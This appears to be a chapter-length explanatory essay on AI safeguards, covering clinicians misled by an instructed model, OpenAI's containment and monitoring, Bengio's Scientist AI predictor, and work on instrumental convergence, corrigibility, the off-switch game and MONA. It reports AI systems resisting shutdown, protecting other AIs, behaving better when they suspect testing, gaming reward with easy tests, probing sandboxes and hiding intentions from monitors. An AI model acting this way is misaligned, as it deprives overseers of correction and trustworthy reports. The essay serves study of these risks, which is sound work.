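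Recent experiments suggest that medical training is not enough to prevent this. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute asked 223 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system classified each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond. The doctors decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the classifications were wrong. The Russian article *Doctors continued to trust mistaken AI prompts despite recovery data* (Khusainov, 2026) reports that they often followed the AI anyway. In one of the two experiments, they also failed to notice that the drug didn't work.

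Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested a harder case, in which the adviser was instructed to mislead. They gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the physicians' own field. Each physician used the same model under two conditions. The model was instructed to steer them towards correct decisions in one and harmful decisions in the other, and the physicians didn't know about either set of instructions.

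| | Model told to help | Model told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from the misleading model. The model led 190 physicians into at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study suspected systematic steering.

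These figures don't show how often ordinary medical AI causes harm, because Barrit and colleagues told the model to mislead. The physicians also worked on written cases, without the colleagues and patients who might have raised doubts. But the experiment directly tests whether an expert with the final say can make an untrustworthy oracle safe, and the result is discouraging. The result matters less for systems that have no motive to mislead, and the study by Vinas, Blanco and Matute is a better guide to those.

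The law may make doctors even less willing to disagree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A hospital could check whether its review is working by planting mistakes among the AI's answers and measuring how many the reviewers catch, though this would only cover the kinds of mistakes the hospital had thought of.

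### When the danger is the user

Isolation protects people from a system, but it does not stop the system's owner from using it to harm them. An oracle that answers every question honestly will help a poisoner as much as a pharmacist. The counterfactual design does not prevent this misuse, since it makes answers more trustworthy whatever people want them for. Restricting the oracle to a short list of possible answers helps more, because a yes-or-no answer cannot contain a recipe for poison.

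Limiting what a system knows helps against misuse when the dangerous subject is separate from the useful one, but often it isn't. A system that finds weaknesses in software so that companies can repair them has the same knowledge that an attacker needs. The safeguard then has to apply to people, for example by requiring two officials to approve each question and keeping a record that outsiders can inspect. This depends on the officials not sharing a bad purpose, which is least certain when the owner is a government or a company with much to gain.

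### OpenAI's containment rules

Leading developers now use some of these measures on general models, including ones they train to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

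OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

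The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders a halt. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools must alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Up to an hour can therefore pass before anyone orders a halt. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent about 30,000 messages an hour, or about 300 in 35 seconds. Automatic stopping avoids most of this delay, but only for events that the monitoring recognises.

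Fortune also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual aims, so monitors who read it may miss a problem. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

Training offline seems to reduce capability less than one might expect, at least in mathematics, since the Navier–Stokes agents worked with a stored copy of the internet. But the isolation ends once OpenAI releases a model, because customers want to connect it to their files and the web. The company then has to rely on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Sequestration also assumes a barrier without gaps, and the September incident shows that this assumption can fail at a leading laboratory.

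OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to justify such safeguards in structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

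Outsiders have also begun to check OpenAI's work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is a better check than self-assessment, but it is a voluntary pilot that OpenAI set up itself and could end, whereas it couldn't end a legal inspection.

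## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to train a system that never acquires goals, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracles on the assumption that the system might already be hostile. Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is the most developed plan for a broadly capable system that is not an agent. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025).

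Bengio and colleagues had set out the plan earlier that year. Of the three conditions of agency, they aimed to build intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. One part of the system generates theories that explain its data, and another uses those theories to work out how probable an answer is. They foresaw using the system to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build safer superintelligence. They also expected it to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

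The 2025 proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) supplies them for the proposal's central component, the Predictor. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. In an April interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he attributed most of that increase to this mathematical work.

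### Recording who said what

Bengio thinks that chatbots acquire hidden goals from both stages of their training, first by imitating people and then by learning to please them. As an example of goals acquired through imitation, he cites experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Doing so would not clearly have helped the models with any task, but people often protect others like themselves.

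His first remedy is to change the training data. Software rewrites each claim X as "source S said X" and adds the date and place, so the new sentence is true even if X is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results are still stated as facts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, but a model trained on the rewritten text would learn only about the people who make it.

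A system that learned only who said what would only predict what people say. So whenever the Predictor has to explain why somebody said X during training, it must also estimate the probability that X is true. This gives it practice with the factual form in subjects such as history, where the data contain few verified facts. Users can then ask about the world directly. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, entering "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" returns a probability of 0.05.

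Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose that half of all such products are safe, and that companies call their products safe 95 per cent of the time when they are and 80 per cent of the time when they aren't. The company's statement should raise the probability that the product is safe from 50 to only 54 per cent. A model that imitated the company would say that the product was safe.

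The method depends on the Predictor taking "X is true" to mean what people mean by it. It might instead learn a similar meaning, such as "well-informed people would agree with X". The two readings give different answers when experts are wrong. The 2026 paper argues that the first reading explains more of the data in fewer words, but it treats this as an assumption that researchers should test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations. The paper also specifies what the rewriting software must do but does not provide it.

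### The target of training

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after one has taken all the evidence into account. If D is the data set and x is the context of a question about y, the target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data arrive. It covers a vast range of causal theories and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The training score measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when every answer matches. An "honest" Predictor, in the narrow sense used here, doesn't choose its answers for their effects, though it can still be wrong if its data are poor.

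Where two theories fit the data equally well, the target averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. Suppose theory A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and implies a 1 per cent risk of a chemical leak, while theory B has a 40 per cent chance and implies a 20 per cent risk. The weighted average is 8.6 per cent, so theory B raises the estimate considerably even though it is probably wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the system has no drive to run an experiment to find out which theory is right.

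For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the answer. If the question is whether a drug will work, it might propose "the drug reaches the lungs". Suppose the Predictor assigns this a 70 per cent probability, and assigns the drug a 60 per cent chance of working if it gets there and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The combined answer is then 43.5 per cent. The system repeats this with other sets of statements, averages the results, and can show them to the user as its reasoning. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Explainer can even be misleading or self-serving, as long as the Predictor is neutral.

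### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the Predictor neutral by ensuring that no training update depends on the effects of the model's deployed outputs. LawZero illustrates the problem this addresses with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the World Cup will go. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor that learns from a fixed set of past records gets no reward for making its predictions come true in this way.

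The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions of a model by how well each performed after release. So a company that kept whichever version brought back the most customers would break the rule, even if every version had learned from fixed data. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and developers may add later events to the data for a future model.

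The 2026 paper turns the rule into a symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Publishing a forecast of a 75 per cent chance of a step to the right makes the chance 75 per cent. A predictor with a hidden preference for position 10 could forecast 75 per cent whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right. The marker would then drift to 10, even though every forecast was accurate.

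Swapping left and right gives equally likely futures, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat opposite positions as mirror images. If it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of a step to the right at position 4, it must forecast a 25 per cent chance of a step to the right at position −4. This symmetry prevents it from steering to 10, which would require forecasting 75 per cent at both positions. The symmetry does not prevent steering to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries available, and real situations seldom have as much symmetry as this example.

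The ideal posterior meets this condition, but a network almost certainly won't at the start of training, and it can fail later by making lopsided errors. The paper therefore requires symmetry of the training process, not of every half-trained network. It acknowledges that outsiders could hardly verify this symmetry by testing a model's behaviour. They would need to inspect the training code and the records of how the developer chose which version to release.

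### The guardrail

A neutral Predictor would tell a poisoner what works. Its scaffold therefore decides whether to release each answer, and asks the Predictor about the risk first. If H is a harmful event that the developers have specified, the scaffold calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | the answer is released) − logit Q(H | the answer is withheld)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen threshold.

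In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent and estimates that releasing this figure would have a 30 per cent chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, Δ would be about 3.7, which means answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42. The user sees only a symbol for "no prediction".

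This comparison assumes that giving no answer is safe. If a doctor asks about an overdose and gets no reply, the patient may die, and the paper says that such cases need a separate analysis. The guardrail is also applied to one answer at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. The threshold for single answers doesn't guarantee that the whole series is safe, so developers must check or assume that separately.

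### The safety bound

Even with a harmless target, training might produce a dangerous predictor before it gets there. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

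To define the two quantities, imagine every predictor that random starting weights could produce, sorted into bands by training error.

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- **C_bad** is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band. If training can raise that share up to 1,000-fold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can raise it up to 100-million-fold, the limit is one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

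The limit holds overall because training ends in some band and the limit holds in each band. It is useful only if the two quantities are small.

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot with the Predictor as its guardrail. To harm 100 users severely, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

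The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and independence is a very favourable assumption. If one misunderstanding, such as taking emotional dependence for a sign of recovery, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as one in 100. A trained network applies the same concepts everywhere, so mistakes with a common cause seem more likely than independent ones.

C_bad should be small because training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This could happen if the features that make a network accurate also tended to make it dangerous. To test for this, LawZero's researchers suggest comparing networks with similar training error to see whether any information available to the training process, such as the direction of the next weight update, predicts which ones are dangerous.

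Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. Sampling is also difficult, because a network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

The paper also offers a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as that ideal would be. The result doesn't show how much computing power is enough.

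### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

A network that learns only to predict might still develop goals, if pursuing goals were a good way to predict. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objects that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, not by trapping an agent in a box. The reply is that the model that fits best may be an agent, because goal-directed methods are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

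LawZero's researchers answer that a hidden agent would still have to deceive the guardrail repeatedly. Its false estimates of harm would differ from the posterior, and training penalises such differences. They therefore require training to include many questions about harm. But the penalty applies only to questions covered in training. A network that could distinguish training from real use might answer accurately during training and falsely afterwards. The defence then depends on the claim that such networks are rare, which brings back the uncertainty about R_shell and C_bad.

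A related worry is that a model may internally represent information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it has to put its reasons into words, and the Predictor then assigns a probability to each. An argument that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion makes these probabilities inconsistent, which training also penalises. The paper describes this as a partial solution, since the network might represent information that no sentence expresses.

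Others object that nobody can compute the exact posterior, because that would require weighing every possible theory against all the data. The reply is that approximation makes the Predictor less accurate but gives it no reason to steer outcomes, and that developers can allow wider margins and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. This is convincing about motive but less reassuring about accuracy, because a system can be confidently wrong and give an answer it should have withheld. The paper argues that such cases become rarer as training continues but accepts that some will remain.

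### Forecasts with several right answers

The Predictor handles self-fulfilling forecasts by treating publication as an action with effects of its own. The scaffold asks what the probability of an event would be if it announced a particular figure q, and looks for a figure that would still be right after the announcement:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The "do" marks the announcement as an outside intervention, so the Predictor treats it as a cause of later events and not as evidence about the past. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a troubled bank, an announcement of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would prove accurate. The Predictor can report this without preferring any of the three. The scaffold has to choose which to announce, and the 2026 paper requires it to follow explicit rules that people can audit.

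The outcome depends heavily on the rule the scaffold uses to choose an announcement. The paper allows it to prefer the one with the least predicted harm, which would be 10 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the scaffold would announce 60 per cent and make a run more likely than not. Whoever decides what to publish should therefore consider outcomes, even though the Predictor should be neutral about them.

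*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which describes itself as complementary to LawZero's work, also locates this problem in the scaffold. It proposes that the system report a range of probabilities when more than one is defensible. A guardrail could then compare the highest probability of harm in that range with its threshold and release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

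All this requires accurate answers about announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, then adding the outcomes to the training data.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper is explicit about its limits, and several of them concern dangers at least as serious as the one it addresses:

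- **Misuse:** The bound does not cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and forbid questions about what an expert would do, such as how a skilled chemist would make a drug.
- **Honest mistakes:** Uncoordinated errors that result from too little data or computing power can still hurt people.
- **Missing or manipulated evidence:** The bound measures safety against the posterior, so it gives no protection from a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the prior.
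- **The definition of harm:** Developers have to choose H. The paper remarks that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.
- **Attacks:** Rewriting should weaken a hidden command such as "ignore previous instructions", because the system records it as something that somebody wrote. The paper expects only partial protection and proves nothing about it.
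- **Several predictors:** The result is for one Predictor, and nobody has shown that it holds when several interact.
- **Agents:** The result does not extend to an agent that someone builds on top of the Predictor.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power is now probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly because he now sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. A Predictor that worked perfectly would be useful to such a group, so he also wants international agreements.

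### Turning the predictor into an agent

LawZero plans to build an agent from the Predictor because customers want agents, and Bengio now presents this as the next stage of the programme. For each possible action, software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. If plan A had a 90 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of harm, and plan B had 80 per cent and 0.1 per cent, software with a 1 per cent limit on harm would pick plan B. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, recalled that critics had once objected that someone could easily convert the Predictor into an agent in this way.

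An agent could search for plans that pass the check, including harmful plans that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. If the Predictor cleared one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tried 100,000 harmful plans would find about ten that passed. Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand a determined adversary forever. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together in one network, having the guardrail estimate how reliable its own answers are, and stopping the agent from optimising where that reliability is low. He says that the same kind of mathematics will give this agent similar guarantees.

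Lu and Bengio describe a more modest role for the Predictor, as one safeguard among several. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. Independent checks and limits on the agent's permissions would also apply, so a mistake by the Predictor would not necessarily be disastrous.

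### Cost and progress

Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same networks and most of the same methods. Running one alongside an existing, equally capable agent would roughly double the computing bill, though he thinks a guardrail that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller. According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a full-scale version would need billions. He reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

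Wiblin was also sceptical of Bengio's suggestion that honest training might make models more capable, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too busy competing with one another to try a different approach, but neither point is evidence that the method works.

The case for this approach is still theoretical. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and Bengio said in April that a working prototype was planned. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

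Early versions may be smaller models or adaptations of existing language models. The theory assumes a network that starts from random weights and sees only rewritten data, so a system adapted from a chatbot could retain the tendencies that the rewriting is meant to keep out. Bengio concedes that the mathematics probably won't apply to the first versions but thinks they would still be better guardrails than current monitors. He says LawZero must show that its models are more honest than others of the same size, and no less capable, to persuade companies or governments to fund further development.

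## Safeguards for systems that pursue goals

An agent can defeat a safeguard that would reliably contain a tool. A protein predictor stays on its isolated computer because its calculations don't involve network access. An agent working on a software project may look for a way around the isolation if the project needs a file from outside. It might do so only to finish the project, without any dislike of being confined.

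Small flaws in a safeguard matter more when an agent is searching for them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a program can reach. Suppose one of its 10,000 settings is wrong. A program that doesn't probe the sandbox will probably never touch the faulty setting, but an agent that tries the settings one at a time will find it within 10,000 attempts, which may take minutes.

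Developers therefore combine capability control with safeguards that shape a system's goals, which Bostrom calls motivation selection. An agent with suitable goals would leave the faulty setting alone or report it. Groups of agents also need the market rules and monitoring described earlier, but those work better if the agents aren't trying to get around them.

### Why different goals can favour the same means

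In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play good chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, it would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and would try to acquire more computers, because extra computing power helps it win. Bostrom generalised the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

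Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's goals is the least obvious. An agent that wants to cure malaria can predict that it will do less about malaria if somebody changes its goal to designing bridges, so it has a reason to prevent the change. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes such aims as "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization", a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

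The best-known mathematical result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simple case, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three lasting outcomes. If shutdown and the three other outcomes have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these. In the other 18, a patient agent does best by taking the door that keeps it running.

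Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could expect to collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5 and the room has a power of 0.75, because the best of three random numbers is usually higher than a single random number.

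Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever the wider set of options contains a copy of the narrower one. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least half of the ways of rearranging those rewards favour the wider set or are neutral. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, an agent that follows the best possible policy, and rewards that attach to states of the world. Trained systems seldom meet these conditions, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

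"Most reward functions" also means most of the possible ones, and developers do not pick a reward function at random. If they reward the agent in front of the two doors for shutting down, it will shut down. The theorem shows that an agent will usually avoid shutdown unless someone designs its reward function to prevent that.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a more basic objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). An agent won't necessarily pursue a means just because it would be useful for many goals. Suppose an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Better technology and a large fortune would be useful for many goals, but acquiring them would only delay the milk. Gallow also describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing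 the right one changes its goal back. The agent has no reason to preserve its present goal, because the best way to achieve that goal is to press the button that changes it.

Gallow then asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choices that leave it more options later. He finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. A bias can also be too weak to support a prediction. If one of an agent's 1,000 options is five times as likely as each of the others, the agent still picks it only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

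This weakens the argument that an agent will grab resources, but it gives less reassurance that an agent will accept correction. Shutdown removes later choices and retraining changes desires, so the biases Gallow does find would set an agent against its developers' attempts to stop or repair it. People also give agents more ambitious tasks than fetching milk, and a goal such as running a profitable company gives an agent much more use for money and time.

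### Training on written principles

If resistance depends on an agent's goals, developers can try to give it goals that include accepting limits. Anthropic does this partly with written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) introduced the method. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principles, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the preferred answers.

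Written principles are easier to inspect and debate than millions of separate ratings, and they let developers address a danger directly. For example, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of rules against acting covertly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

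Those are large reductions, and the tests covered situations that the training had not. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they thought so. The same difficulty arises with the simulated mouse that learns to run to a corner instead of to the cheese. A model that has adopted a principle gives the same answers in training as one that follows the principle only when somebody might be grading it, so training can't favour the first.

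### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting them. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted it to hold even if developers had made a mistake in the agent's other goals. They set four requirements for a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
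- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least tells its programmers about them.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

It is hard to write a goal that makes an agent accept shutdown without seeking it. Suppose an agent values completing its work at 100 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone gives it an expected value of 50, while disabling the button at a loss of 5 gives it 95. Raising the value of shutdown to 150 reverses the problem, because the agent then does best by getting someone to press the button.

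Soares and colleagues examine a compromise called utility indifference. The designers compensate the agent for what shutdown costs it:

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

U_N is the value of the agent's normal work, U_S is the value of shutting down properly, and the agent receives U_S + θ if someone presses the button. In the example θ is 100, so the agent expects 100 either way and would lose 5 by interfering.

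But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent does better by leaving it loose. It also has no reason to make sure that a program it writes to help with its work stops when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they considered met all their requirements.

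Elliott Thornley has since suggested using incomplete preferences, which he defended in the debate over the coherence argument. His agent would have preferences between two futures only if it ran for the same length of time in both, so it would never give up anything to change when it is shut down. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in grid worlds by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random while still collecting rewards effectively within each. However, a grid world contains no long projects with deadlines, the tasks that give an agent the most reason to keep running.

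### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows how this could work. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the person it serves would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

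Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A person with perfect judgment would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. If the action has an 80% chance of being good and worth 10, and stopping it is worth 0, then deferring to the person has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch working, because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

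Real judges make mistakes. If the judge errs with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

| How often the judge errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4 | Defer |
| 30% | 4.4 | 4 | Defer |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4 | Act at once |

The robot stops deferring once the judge errs more than a third of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so the robot does better by ignoring any judge who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Doctors in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues erred far more often than that when a model misled them.

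This isn't necessarily a fault if the robot does know better, since overruling it would then make people worse off by their own standards. But an agent may be confident and wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructed cases in which a programming error in the robot's account of what people might value removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command, so the off switch fails when people need it. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility for this situation, and uncertainty alone doesn't provide it.

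Perfect judges don't fully solve the problem either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024), in which the robot and the person see different things, shows that a robot helping a perfectly rational person may still do best to avoid shutdown, because it knows something that the person doesn't and can't easily communicate it. Asking also takes time, which the game leaves out. In the example, if deferring delays the action enough to lower its value by 4 points, even a perfect judge is no longer worth consulting.

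### Rewarding one step at a time

Many dangerous plans have an early step that pays off only later, such as disabling a safeguard now in order to earn more reward afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the early step because it passes credit back from later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to cut that connection in *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods strengthen a step according to different quantities:

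- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward for this step, plus the rewards for all later steps, usually with less weight on distant ones
- MONA: the reward for this step, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be

The overseer looks ahead, so the agent can still learn to prepare for the future. But the agent learns only from what the overseer expects a step to achieve, not from what the step later achieves.

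One MONA experiment used a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training would then favour trivial tests. An overseer who reads the tests might give the thorough ones 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.2, so MONA would favour the thorough ones. In the experiment, ordinary training did lead the model to write tests that were too easy, which raised its measured reward while the quality of its programs fell, and MONA prevented this.

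Under MONA, an agent can't easily discover a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. A program trained on their approval would have learned to avoid it. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from gaming a single step. A flattering report that wins immediate approval gets the same reward as it would under ordinary training, so the method depends on overseers who can tell a useful step from one that merely looks useful.

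LawZero wants consequence-invariant training to produce a predictor with no stake in outcomes, whereas MONA trains an agent that still acts to get results but has had less practice at long plans that people can't follow. A developer who needs an agent could use MONA now, because it changes how credit is assigned and leaves the rest of the training much the same.

### Goals stored in plain language

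Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents are much safer than the agents earlier writers feared. In a language agent, software built around a language model stores beliefs, plans and goals as sentences and uses the model to decide what to do next. Their main example is a simulated town of 25 characters built by researchers at Stanford and Google. A single sentence gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, who passed the news on, and several came at the right time.

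Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe that this design eases three problems:

- **Misspecified goals:** Developers can state a goal in words and don't have to express it as a score. A boat-racing program that OpenAI trained on points went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. A language agent told to win the race would understand that it had to finish.
- **Misgeneralised goals:** The goal is a sentence in a file, so it stays the same when the surroundings change. Nothing like the mouse's confusion between the cheese and the corner can arise from the sentence itself.
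- **Opaque reasoning:** People can read the agent's memory and plans, and can edit them.

The argument assumes that the sentences control what the agent does. That is less plausible now than it was in 2023, because developers use much more reinforcement learning, which can build tendencies into the weights that aren't written in any file. A model may also understand that the sentence means "finish the race" and still do what earned points in training.

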